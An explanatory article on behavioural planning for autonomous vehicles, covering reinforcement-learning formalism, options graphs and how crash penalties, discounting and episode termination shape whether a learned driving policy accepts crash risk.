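# Manoeuvre-level planning for self-driving cars and why naive reinforcement learning falls short on safety

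## The layers of a driving system and the basic terms of reinforcement learning

Manoeuvre-level planning is the part of automated driving that decides whether a car should change lane, merge, overtake, yield or carry on. The software makes such a decision about once a second, and the car takes several seconds to carry it out. This places manoeuvre planning between route planning, which mostly happens before the trip, and steering, which is continuous. Most of the difficulty comes from other people, because sensors can measure a neighbouring car's position and speed but not whether its driver is about to brake or has looked in the mirror.

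Reinforcement learning is one family of methods for building software that makes these choices. A program tries out actions, normally in a simulator, receives a numerical score after each one, and gradually learns to choose actions that lead to a higher total score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists the method's wins over human champions in Go, StarCraft II, car racing and drone racing among the reasons for the interest in using it for driving. A program can lose many games of Go while learning without doing any harm, but the equivalent failures on a public road would be unacceptable. Even if it practises only in simulation, it still has to face real traffic for the first time.

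### From sensors to steering

A self-driving system is usually described as a chain of modules. *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Behavioural Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Leurent, 2020), a doctoral thesis prepared with the carmaker Renault, divides the chain into perception, decision and control. It further divides decision into route planning, behavioural planning and motion planning, which work at different timescales.

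Suppose a car (the "ego vehicle") is on a slip road to the right of a motorway that it needs to join. Perception turns the raw sensor data into a description of the scene: the lane markings, the end of the slip road, a lorry almost level with the ego vehicle in the nearest motorway lane, and a van some way behind the lorry and closing. Route planning has already searched the road network for the shortest way to the destination, and its output at this point is "join this motorway". Behavioural planning has to pick the manoeuvre: accelerate and merge ahead of the lorry, merge between the lorry and the van, or slow down and let both pass.

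Suppose the behavioural planner picks the gap. Motion planning turns that choice into a continuous path and speed profile, say a drift of three and a half metres to the left over four seconds while the speed rises from 20 to 25 metres per second. The tyres must have enough grip for this motion, and the passengers must be able to tolerate it. Control works the throttle and steering to keep the car on that path. If the van now speeds up and the gap starts to close, accurate steering will not help, and the behavioural planner has to respond at its next decision. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two planners by their output, with the behaviour layer switching among a few discrete behaviours and the motion planner producing a continuous trajectory.

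According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), rule-based modules were the dominant design for more than two decades, but the industry is now shifting to end-to-end systems, in which neural networks learn the driving task from fleet data. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its modular code with such an architecture. One motive for the shift is that modules work poorly together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of perception modules optimised for detection scores that have only a weak bearing on planning. However, the same survey treats "end-to-end" as an overloaded term, and many systems with that label keep considerable internal structure.

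Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is a case in between. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company trains its model end to end but also has it output explicit objects and road elements so that a safety check can use them. Waymo (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that monitors every trajectory the driving system proposes. It therefore seems best to read the layers as names for jobs. A labelled module or some part of a large network still has to decide whether to take the gap in front of the van.

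### Driving as a decision process

Reinforcement learning requires the behavioural planner's task to be written in a fixed mathematical form. Leurent's thesis provides a compact one, along with an open-source simulator, highway-env, that implements it.

The *state* $s_t$ describes the situation at decision step $t$. Leurent represents it as a table with one row per vehicle, including the ego vehicle, and four numbers per row: two position coordinates, the forward speed and the heading. With a dozen neighbours, the table holds about fifty numbers. Leurent assumes that perception delivers all of them without error, and that route planning and control already work. The table omits the shape of the road, so a policy that learns from these numbers alone suits only the kind of road it trained on.

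The *action* $a_t$ is what the planner picks. There are five: change to the left lane, change to the right lane, drive faster, drive slower, or hold speed and lane. "Faster" and "slower" move the target speed by 5 metres per second, and simple controllers underneath handle throttle and steering. Farama Foundation's *Actions*, part of the simulator's current documentation, adds that an impossible choice, such as a lane change at the edge of the road, counts as holding. On the slip road, "left" means going for the motorway. (The simulator's ready-made merge task reverses the roles: the Farama Foundation code puts the ego vehicle on the motorway already and rewards it partly for making room.)

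Leurent's planner makes one decision a second over a horizon of about a dozen seconds, long enough to give way to another road user and then merge. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, used a shorter time step, with ten decisions a second, to study a merge in which two streams of traffic cross over. The car began to prepare 300 metres before a 100-metre merge area and travelled at about 16 metres per second, so one episode lasted roughly 250 steps. At one decision a second, it would last about 25. An action that lasts many time steps, such as a complete lane change, is called an *option*.

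The transition probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ is the probability of reaching state $s_{t+1}$ after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. In highway-env, a simple model of vehicle motion and hand-written rules for the other drivers produce the next state. The table omits the other drivers' destinations and driving habits, so the same action in the same state can turn out well one time and badly another.

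A *Markov decision process* $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$ consists of the possible states $S$, the possible actions $A$, the transition probabilities $P$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that real traffic satisfies this assumption, because other road users need not behave that way.

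A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives a probability for each action in each state. Beside the lorry it might be 70% hold, 20% slower and 10% left. The *reward* is the score for a single step, and Leurent's is about as plain as a driving reward can be:

$$R(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the ego vehicle is at full speed}\\ 0 & \text{if it has collided with another vehicle}\\ 0.5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

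The reward is deliberately crude and gives no points for keeping a safe distance. Leurent hopes the car will learn to do this anyway, because the car in front could brake at any time and a tailgater would hit it. The reward also deliberately avoids negative numbers. If the car lost a point for every slow second, it could improve its total in a traffic jam by crashing, since a crash ends the episode. Farama Foundation's *Rewards* also warns of this, although the simulator's default numbers have changed since the thesis. Farama Foundation's *Highway* lists −1 for a collision, up to 0.4 for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping right, which the software then rescales to lie between 0 and 1.

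The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards possibly counting for less. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. Because traffic is uncertain the return is a random quantity, and the standard objective is its average, the *expected return*:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

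The three possible episodes below, each with twelve decisions, show what goes into that average. Each is scored with Leurent's reward, both without discounting and with an illustrative $\gamma$ of 0.9.

| Episode | Return, $\gamma=1$ | Return, $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed throughout, no crash | 12 | 7.18 |
| Below full speed throughout, no crash | 6 | 3.59 |
| Full speed for six seconds, then a crash | 6 | 4.69 |

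Without discounting, crashing halfway earns the same return as driving slowly and safely, but with discounting it earns more. Driving fast without crashing earns more than either, so a trained policy wouldn't necessarily crash on purpose. The comparison between crashing and driving slowly matters once traffic rules out driving fast without crashing.

The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the car follows policy $\pi$. The *action-value function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the car first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. An optimal policy maximises these values in every state.

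### How a policy improves

Value-based methods estimate $Q$ for the best possible policy, and the car then takes whichever action has the highest number. They rely on a consistency condition: an action's value should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows. Q-learning, the standard example, compares each observed step with that condition and corrects the estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the discrepancy:

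$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose the estimate for "left" is 5.0, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$. The car moves over, receives a reward of 0.5 and arrives in a state $s'$ whose best action has an estimated value of 6.0. The target is then $0.5+0.9\times 6.0=5.9$, and the estimate rises to 5.09. If the move had ended in a collision, the target would have been 0 and the estimate would have dropped to 4.5. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so no table could hold an entry for every state. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network, which lets experience with one gap carry over to similar gaps. Li and colleagues find that value-based methods are widely used for behavioural planning, where the list of actions is short.

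Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is typically a neural network with weights $\theta$, and the program runs whole episodes, records each return $G$, and shifts the weights so that actions from high-scoring episodes become more probable. The estimate from one episode of $T$ steps is

$$\hat\nabla = G\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

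Each term in the sum is the change in the weights that would make the action at step $t$ more likely, and $G$ scales that change. Averaged over many episodes, the estimate points in the direction in which expected return rises fastest. An estimate from a single episode is very noisy, because one successful merge makes everything the car did on the way more likely, including a pointless burst of speed ten seconds earlier. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by learning a value function alongside the policy and using it to judge the actions. Two of these, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), dominate recent work, according to Li and colleagues. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the gradient formula doesn't need the Markov assumption, which also makes it attractive for traffic.

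With either method, the program learns about the penalty for collisions from episodes in which cars collide. This is one reason training happens in simulators. As Leurent remarks, learning by trial and error on real roads would mean having cars break the rules and cause accidents.

### Naive reinforcement learning

Naive reinforcement learning combines these pieces in the most direct way. An engineer writes one reward by hand, in which a crash is only a penalty, and the program learns a policy that maximises the expected return. The policy then controls the car with nothing to check its actions.

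Probably few engineers would put the naive recipe on a public road. Ye and colleagues say it is common to add rules that screen a learned action before the car executes it, and Waymo calls its own validation layer "non-negotiable". The recipe is still the natural starting point, and it is hard to judge a fix without knowing which fault it addresses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise several distinct objections to the recipe in quick succession, and these are easy to confuse.

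One claim is that maximising expected return is the wrong objective. Frequent small gains can outweigh a rare disaster in an average, so the policy with the highest expected return may be one that occasionally crashes. Leurent describes the optimal agent as one that risks an occasional collision if that makes it more efficient the rest of the time. Whether it does so depends on the size of the crash penalty. If the objective is wrong, unlimited data and a perfect optimiser would only find the wrong policy more reliably.

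A separate claim is that no feasible amount of data is enough to learn the objective, even with the crash penalty set correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give one accident in a billion episodes as an example of an acceptable rate. A program that drove that well would need about a billion episodes, on average, to produce a single crash. The strength of this argument depends on how many episodes a simulator can run.

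The remaining claim is about whether a learned policy can be trusted. Even if the objective is right and training went well, the result is a neural network that did well on average in the situations that came up, and its behaviour in other situations is unknown. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that hard safety constraints belong outside the learned part of the system. Good enough constraints might even make a poorly chosen objective tolerable. A policy that almost never crashes in simulation is evidence against the claim about data, but much weaker evidence that the policy can drive safely on a real road without these constraints.

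## Why the choice of manoeuvre is planned separately

A planner could skip choosing a manoeuvre and compute steering and throttle directly, ten or more times a second. This would probably work on an empty road. It gets harder with the van behind the lorry, because the ego vehicle has to join the motorway either ahead of the van or behind it.

### Ahead or behind

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues specify that when two paths cross, a car that goes first should reach the crossing point at least half a second before the other vehicle, and a car that gives way should reach it at least half a second after. If the van will reach the merge point in 4 seconds, the ego vehicle should arrive within 3.5 seconds or after at least 4.5 seconds. Arriving at 3.2 or 4.8 seconds is safe, but averaging those two plans would put both vehicles at the merge point at 4.0 seconds.

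This is awkward for software that plans a path by making small improvements to an initial guess. If the guess passes ahead of the van, small changes won't turn it into a plan that passes behind, because the plans in between are worse than either. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) used an optimiser of this kind in *A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios*. It guarantees only the best plan near its starting point, and its behaviour depended heavily on its target speed. With a high target, the car tried to pass slower cars whenever a gap appeared, even in dense traffic. They therefore put a learned policy above the optimiser to choose among nine versions of it, each with a different target speed.

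The car can sometimes delay the choice by easing off the throttle, which keeps both plans open until the slip road runs out. A compromise between the two plans becomes unsafe only at the merge point.

The choice of manoeuvre is also made less often than steering adjustments, and its value may become clear only much later. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lane to prepare for a merge and sees the benefit only after it has merged. If it changes lane 300 metres before the merge area at 16 metres per second, it takes nearly 19 seconds to get there. If the car reconsiders its choice every tenth of a second when two plans are almost equally good, small errors in another vehicle's estimated speed can switch its preference back and forth, and it may end up carrying out neither plan.

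The van's driver might slow down to let the car in, speed up to close the gap, or not notice the car at all, and the response may depend on what the car does first. Leurent attributes the "freezing robot problem" to planners that assume other vehicles move independently of the car. These planners face so much uncertainty about the traffic that they struggle wherever they have to negotiate. In 2020, he called behavioural planning the only neglected link in the chain. The problem that motivated his thesis came from Renault's engineers, whose driver-assistance systems struggled to merge.

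The need to negotiate with other drivers is a weaker reason for a separate layer than the gap between the two safe plans. Negotiation requires a model of how other drivers react, but a planner of continuous trajectories could have one too.

### Hand-written planners

In November 2007 the US defence research agency DARPA held the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles through a mock town with live traffic. According to Orzechowski, Burger and Lauer (2020), most of the vehicles that did well there or in test rides on public roads used finite state machines to make decisions. A finite state machine is a list of situations the software can be in, such as "following the lane" or "waiting at the stop line", with hand-written conditions for moving from one to another.

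The winner was Boss, a modified Chevrolet Tahoe from a team led by Carnegie Mellon University. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) divides Boss's behavioural layer into lane driving, intersection handling and goal selection. The layer decided when to change lane and whose turn it was at a junction. It then gave the motion planner a maximum speed and a goal, such as a position in a particular lane. The motion planner picked several points at a fixed distance ahead, each with a different sideways offset, and generated a smooth and a sharp trajectory to each. It scored every trajectory on factors such as closeness to obstacles and distance from the lane centre, and the car followed the best one.

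Stanford's Junior, which came second, had a similar division. *Junior* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008) describes several motion planners under a hierarchical state machine that triggered different behaviours and prevented deadlocks, such as two robots at a junction each waiting for the other. Caltech and Ohio State also used state machines, according to *Situational Reasoning for Road Driving* and Kurt and Özgüner's *Hybrid State System Development for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Urban Scenarios*.

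The contest suited this approach. Its rules named the manoeuvres that each vehicle would need:

- passing parked or slow vehicles
- taking turns at junctions with several stop signs
- merging into fast-moving traffic
- turning left across oncoming traffic
- parking
- making a U-turn at a blocked road

The teams also received a digital map, and speeds rarely exceeded 30 miles per hour. An engineer could write and test a response to each item on the list.

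No such list exists for public roads, and responses that work individually can conflict. Suppose the car has one rule for pulling out around a stationary vehicle and another for waiting its turn behind the queue at a junction. If the car ahead has stopped thirty metres short of a junction, an engineer has to write a further rule to decide whether it has broken down or is queueing. The number of possible transitions between states also grows quickly, from 30 with six states to 132 with twelve. Many of these will never be needed, but the engineer has to consider each one to find out which.

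Leurent thinks state machines are unlikely to scale to complex scenes, because responses written for specific cases are hard to combine. Orzechowski and colleagues know of no general framework for deciding when a car should switch from ordinary cruise control to a lane change, a cooperative merge or a parking planner. Ilievski, Sedwards and colleagues (2019), in *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving*, add that state machines cope poorly with noisy sensor data. Baker and Dolan (2008), who helped build Boss for the Urban Challenge, are more optimistic about its behavioural software. In *Traffic Interaction in the Urban Challenge*, they present it as adaptable to the vehicle's growing capabilities. Ilievski and colleagues also stress the advantage that an engineer can read hand-written logic, trace a decision back to a rule, and check the logic with ordinary software inspections.

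In *Behavior Planning at Urban Intersections through Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Qiao, Schneider and Dolan of Carnegie Mellon compared a simple rule with a learned planner in simulated left turns across dense oncoming traffic. The rule was a fixed threshold on the estimated time to collision, tuned for a good average result. The rule-based car completed 51.61% of the turns, crashed in 19.35% and ran out of time in 17.20%. The learned planner completed 98.8% and crashed in 0.8%. The rule-based car also left the road in 11.83% of the runs, which a poor choice of gap doesn't obviously explain, so the test probably measured more than the decision rule. A single threshold is also much cruder than the state machines of 2007.

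### The double merge

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose a scenario that is notoriously hard to handle with hand-written rules. Traffic enters a merge area from the left and the right. Some drivers on each side need to cross over while others want to stay on their side, and a car that fails to cross in time ends up on the wrong side. Listing every combination of paths the vehicles might take is impractical in busy traffic.

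The learned policy receives the lane geometry, the free space around the car, and the position, velocity and heading of every vehicle within 100 metres. Three hundred metres before the merge area, it also receives the side the car has to finish on. The reward depends on whether the merge succeeds, how smoothly the car drives and how comfortable the manoeuvre is for everyone else.

The 400 metres of approach and merge take 25 seconds, so an episode has roughly $T=250$ steps at ten decisions a second. Neither the duration nor the decision rate is easy to reduce directly, because a shorter episode would end before the outcome and a lower decision rate would make the car too slow to react.

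### Why long episodes make learning noisy

The sum in the policy-gradient estimate has one term for each of those $T$ steps. If only a few actions affected the outcome, the other terms average to zero but still add noise.

A toy example shows how much. Take a policy with a single adjustable weight that chooses "left" or "stay" with equal probability at every step. The return is $+1$ if it chooses "left" at one decisive step and $-1$ otherwise, and the other choices make no difference. Each term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is then $+\tfrac12$ for "left" and $-\tfrac12$ for "stay". The true gradient is $\tfrac12$, all of it from the decisive step, and the variance of the estimate from one episode is

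$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\nabla)=\frac{T}{4}-\frac14=\frac{T-1}{4}$$

| | $T=250$ | $T=25$ |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate from one episode | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| Episodes needed for a standard error of 0.1 | 6,225 | 600 |

With 250 steps, the noise in a single episode is about sixteen times as large as the signal, and none of it comes from crashes. Cutting the steps by a factor of ten cuts the number of episodes needed by roughly the same factor. Real driving policies don't choose actions by coin flip, so the exact numbers mean little, but the noise generally grows with $T$. It can grow faster if the return also grows with the length of the episode, as it does when the car collects a reward at every step.

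Subtracting a *baseline*, a typical return, before multiplying can also reduce the variance. The program then reinforces only better-than-usual episodes, and the average of the estimate doesn't change. (In the toy example the mean return is already zero, so subtracting it has no effect.) An actor-critic method can do better if its value function learns which step was decisive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead fitted a baseline by linear regression, because such a value function is harder to estimate without the Markov assumption. The argument from long horizons is therefore strongest against the plain estimator and weaker against a method such as PPO.

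Long episodes also make it hard to find a good manoeuvre by chance. If a lane change needs four seconds of steady movement and the policy picks "keep moving over" or "go back" with equal probability ten times a second, the chance of it picking "keep moving over" forty times in a row is about one in a trillion, compared with one in two if the lane change is a single action.

### Options and the options graph

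That single action is an option, meaning it has a condition for starting, a way of acting while it runs, and a condition for ending. The learning program treats the whole lane change as one step, with one choice at the beginning and one accumulated reward at the end.

Li, Sun and colleagues use a simple version, in which the learned policy picks one of the nine optimisers and keeps it for a fixed number of simulator steps, partly to make training more stable. A more flexible design ends an option when its task is complete or when circumstances change. On the slip road, for example, the car might abandon the merge because the van has closed the gap.

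Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues arrange the planner's choices in an *options graph*, a branching diagram that the planner follows from a root to an endpoint, with a small learned policy at each junction. At the root of the graph for the double merge, the planner distinguishes between preparing for the merge area and being in it. It then chooses whether to change lane or stay. If it chooses to change from lane 2 to lane 3, it picks "go", which aims for the centre of lane 3, "stay", which keeps to lane 2 for now, or "push", which aims for the line between the lanes to put pressure on other drivers to make room. Next, it decides whether to accelerate, slow down or hold its speed. Finally, it labels each neighbouring vehicle in turn as one to give way to, go ahead of or keep a distance from. A separate trajectory planner, which involves no learning, turns these choices into a path.

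The graph breaks the choice of manoeuvre into about a dozen decisions, each among two or three alternatives. Without it, the planner would have to choose among 137,781 combinations of seven lateral positions, three speed choices and three labels for each of eight neighbouring cars. The same network labels every neighbour, so it doesn't have to learn about each one separately.

The graph shortens the horizon in two ways. The planner needs to revisit high-level choices, such as whether to change lane, only about once a second or when an option ends, which cuts 250 steps to about 25. Low-level choices still happen ten times a second, but once the planner has chosen "change lane" and "go", it can learn how to label the neighbours from episodes of two or three seconds, or 20 to 30 steps.

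The drawback of the shorter low-level episodes is that somebody has to write a reward for them, and a reward that covers three seconds can't reflect a consequence that arrives after ten. For example, going ahead of a van may look fine for three seconds and still leave the car boxed in at the end of the merge area.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained the system first to imitate human drivers and then with policy gradients in a simulator. They describe the result as "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment", because the simulator, the sensing software, the trajectory planner and the human driving data were all proprietary. They released videos but gave no success rate, no collision rate and no comparison with a policy trained without the graph. Their mathematical argument that the graph lowers variance is fairly convincing, but they didn't measure the effect.

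### What a separate layer costs

When a separate layer chooses the manoeuvre, an engineer has to decide what information it passes to the motion planner. In Boss, this was a position and a speed limit. In the system that Li, Sun and colleagues built, it is only a target speed, so the learned policy cannot specify a path behind one particular car. The options graph conveys much more, but recordings of human drivers lack some of the labels needed to train it. They show the path a car took without recording decisions such as "push" or "give way". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could infer these labels for neighbouring vehicles from where the cars ended up. They had to train other parts of the graph indirectly, by maximising the probability of the path the human actually took.

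The set of available actions can also lack a manoeuvre the car needs. Leurent's five actions let the car keep its lane or change it, but include nothing like "push". A policy limited to these actions can never learn that edging towards the line might persuade another driver to make room. The other system's nine target speeds stop at 9 metres per second, about 32 kilometres per hour, which is reasonable for the junction and roundabout where its designers tested it but too slow for a motorway.

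Sometimes the behavioural planner picks a manoeuvre that the motion planner can't carry out. For example, it may choose a gap ahead of a van that the car can't reach in time with comfortable acceleration. Ilievski and colleagues point out that avoiding this may require the behavioural planner to solve part of the motion planner's problem, which duplicates work. Their solutions can still differ because the behavioural planner usually works with fewer constraints. Li, Sun and colleagues use a reward that penalises episodes that end because the low-level controller failed, which at least trains the policy to avoid such choices.

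One remedy is to generate many feasible paths first and then select the best manoeuvre from among them. The planner can then base its choice on exactly what the car would do, but it has to compute many paths that it will never use.

Qiao and colleagues, by contrast, had trouble because they used too few layers. They first connected the learned manoeuvre choice directly to learned steering and throttle. When the car had to go straight on, sometimes changing lane around an obstruction, it steered badly and couldn't stay centred in its lane. They then added a layer between the two that picked a point for the car to drive towards, and a conventional controller followed that point.

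### End-to-end systems

A network that goes straight from sensor data to a trajectory is not limited to a fixed list of manoeuvres and needs no hand-designed interface between planners. Ilievski and colleagues observed in 2019 that such a network selects the manoeuvre implicitly, which they said makes the choice hard for people to inspect. They also objected that training needs large labelled datasets and sophisticated simulators, which academic groups may not have. Data is less of a problem for a company with a large fleet on the road, but any network that outputs only a path is still hard to inspect.

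Recent research systems differ on whether to choose a named manoeuvre before producing a trajectory. *MindDrive* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists UniAD, VAD and DiffusionDrive among the systems that map sensor data directly to trajectories or control commands. In the MindDrive system, one part of a language model picks a named "meta-action" and another part turns it into a trajectory. AlphaDrive also treats driving decisions as the actions to be learned. According to Fu and colleagues, systems like AlphaDrive struggle to convert a decision into a precise, human-like path, which is the old interface problem. MindDrive learns this conversion from examples, although people still designed the list of meta-actions.

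Fu and colleagues use a short list of decisions mainly because learning by trial and error is inefficient over continuous trajectories. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made a similar argument for options nine years earlier. The argument is more about how a system learns than how it drives afterwards, so a network that learns mostly by imitating recorded trajectories has less need of the list.

Such a network could, however, blend the plan to pass ahead of the van and the plan to pass behind it into one that causes a collision. One way to avoid this is to generate several distinct candidate trajectories, as DiffusionDrive does, but the system must then select one.

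## What maximising expected reward permits

Suppose training works perfectly. The program has unlimited simulated traffic, calculates the exact expected return of every possible policy and picks the policy with the highest return. If the car still has crashes it could have avoided, the objective is at fault.

### Merge or wait

Leurent imagines a car at the entrance to a roundabout. If it merges, it succeeds with probability $1-\delta$ and receives a reward of 1. With probability $\delta$ it has an accident and receives $-(1-\delta)/\delta$. If it waits, it receives 0 for certain.

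| | Merge | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a crash | $\delta$ | 0 |
| Expected reward | 0 | 0 |
| Worst possible reward | $-(1-\delta)/\delta$ | 0 |
| Worst possible reward if $\delta=0.001$ | −999 | 0 |

The average reward for merging is zero, since $(1-\delta)\times 1-\delta\times\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}=0$. A program that chooses by average reward alone therefore won't favour waiting, even though only merging can end in a crash.

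The example shows how strongly the best policy can depend on the penalty. It doesn't show that expected reward favours crashing, because Leurent chose the penalty to produce this tie. With $\delta=0.001$, the best policy is to merge every time if the penalty is 998 and to wait every time if it is 1,000. A car that merges a thousand times at these odds has a 63% chance of at least one crash.

### The penalty at which caution wins

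The same comparison works for any two policies. Let $g$ be the expected reward from everything except crashes, $p$ the probability of a crash and $r$ the size of the crash penalty. The expected return is then $g-pr$, and the cautious policy wins when

$$r>\frac{g_{\text{reckless}}-g_{\text{cautious}}}{p_{\text{reckless}}-p_{\text{cautious}}}$$

The numerator is the reward gained by recklessness, and the denominator is the crash probability that recklessness adds. Suppose completing a manoeuvre earns 1 and giving up on it earns 0.

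| | Reckless | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of completing the manoeuvre | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Probability of a crash | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Expected return with $r=100$ | 0.98 | 0.8999 |
| Expected return with $r=1{,}000$ | 0.89 | 0.899 |

The threshold is $0.09/0.000099$, or about 909. Over a million attempts, the reckless policy completes 90,000 more manoeuvres and has 99 more crashes, which is 909 extra manoeuvres per extra crash. The crash penalty therefore sets how many completed manoeuvres make up for one crash. An engineer who sets it to 100 has accepted one crash in exchange for 100 completed manoeuvres, perhaps without realising it.

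Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues arrive at a much larger penalty. They consider an overtaking manoeuvre in which an accident earns $-r$ and every other episode earns between −1 and 1. Accidents with probability $p$ contribute $-pr$ to the expected return. If $r$ is small compared with $1/p$, this term is negligible, and a policy that occasionally crashes can earn a higher expected return by overtaking successfully more often. They conclude that holding the accident probability to $p$ requires $r\gg 1/p$. For one accident in a billion episodes, the penalty would have to be far more than a billion.

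The threshold formula gives a penalty of about $1/p$ when taking the risk gains about 1 and adds a crash probability of $p$. This is exactly the case at the roundabout, where the car either takes the risk or gets nothing. In the worked example, $1/p$ for the reckless policy is 10,000, but a penalty of 909 is enough because recklessness gains only 0.09. If the cautious policy completed 98.99% of its manoeuvres, a penalty of just over 1 would be enough. So $1/p$ is about the right size when the car must either accept the risk or abandon the manoeuvre, but too high when the car could complete the manoeuvre with a little more care.

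A large enough penalty does work for a perfect optimiser. Suppose that at least one available policy never crashes. It earns at least −1, while a policy that crashes with probability $p$ earns at most $(1-p)-pr$. The second can be optimal only if

$$p\le\frac{2}{r+1}$$

A penalty of two billion therefore keeps the accident rate below one in a billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't deny this, but they claim that expected reward can't ensure safety "without causing a serious variance problem", meaning that such a large and rare penalty makes the return too noisy to learn from. This objection concerns the learning process and doesn't apply to a perfect optimiser.

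### How discounting and early endings change the price

Discounting often makes the effective penalty for a crash smaller than the one an engineer writes down, because the benefit of a risk can come before the crash. If the car gains time immediately by forcing its way into a gap and the crash comes $k$ decisions later, the threshold rises by a factor of $1/\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a delay of ten decisions, a threshold of 909 becomes about 2,600.

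The decision rate also affects how much a future crash counts. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a published reward for city driving with a discount factor of 0.99 applied every 400 milliseconds. A crash ten seconds away counts for 78% of its penalty. If the car decided every 100 milliseconds with the same discount factor, that crash would count for 37%.

Episodes usually end at a crash, which also changes how much a crash lowers the return, because the car loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. The total loss is $r+\gamma V$, where $V$ is the value of the state the car would otherwise have reached. Leurent's reward for highway driving has no explicit crash penalty, so the lost future reward is nearly all that discourages crashing. Suppose a car can earn 0.5 per second by driving slowly with no risk, or 1 per second by driving at full speed with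 some chance of crashing each second. With $\gamma=0.9$, full speed has the higher expected return as long as that chance is below about 9% per second. With $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is about 1% per second, which is still far too high for safe driving.

Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, call the lost future reward a "hidden collision penalty". They trained one-tenth-scale racing cars that could back away from a wall and keep driving, and compared different ways of counting a crash without changing the reward function. The return just before a collision fell almost to zero when they counted a crash as the end of the episode, but by only about a third when they included the driving after recovery. In simulation, every test run of a version that treated recovery as instantaneous ended in a collision, which they attribute to overly aggressive driving.

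Their own method, which penalises the car for the time it actually loses, crashed in 3%, 30% and 33% of test runs on the three simulated tracks. Without an extra step to stabilise learning, those figures were 50%, 97% and 93%. Much of the difference in crash rates therefore comes from how well each version learned, not from how it penalised a crash. Ending a run at a crash is also more realistic for a road car than for a toy that bounces off a wall.

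### When crashing pays

A crash ends the episode, so the car forgoes any later rewards but also avoids any later penalties. If it expects to lose more by continuing than by crashing, the optimal policy is to crash.

In a minimal task from *DERAIL* (2020), a set of test problems for learning algorithms, a program can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. It maximises its total reward by continuing if every step gives a reward of 1, and by ending the episode at once if every step gives a reward of −1. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) uses the term "termination bias" for this incentive to end an episode early.

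The problem is easy to introduce by accident. In the simulator's documentation, Farama repeats Leurent's warning against negative rewards but also states that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That holds only if a crash doesn't shorten the episode. Otherwise, subtracting a constant from every reward penalises long episodes more than short ones.

In *reward redesign*, the developer 7174andy describes a traffic simulation that subtracted about 0.5 points at each step and 1 point for a collision. An episode could last 5,000 steps, so crashing at step 100 avoided roughly 2,400 points in penalties, and the program learned to collide early. The developer argues that no fixed penalty can reliably fix this, which seems too strong. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing 0.5 points at every future step adds up to at most 50, so any collision penalty above 50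 removes this particular incentive.

The city-driving reward has the same weakness in milder form. It deducts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision. A car that stood still until the 50-second time limit would lose 50 points, or about 29 after discounting, so it would score higher by hitting something straight away. Leaving its lane would score higher still, because that also ends the episode but loses only 1 point.

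A reward can also penalise a crash less than another way of ending an episode. The reward in *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) deducts 10 for running out of time, and for a collision it deducts 1 plus the car's speed in metres per second. On those two terms alone, any collision below 9 metres per second receives a smaller penalty than a timeout. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists another, less common rule, which limits the total penalty by ending an episode once the car has accumulated a large negative reward.

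### The defence of expected utility

All these examples use badly chosen reward weights, and a defender of expected reward can reply that the answer is to choose better ones. Any usable criterion must trade safety against other goals and accept some chance of a crash because, as Leurent points out, the only way to guarantee safety is to leave the car in the garage. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) also argues that better algorithms and sensors can't eliminate crash risk, because traffic is dense and fast and a car at high speed has limited ability to manoeuvre.

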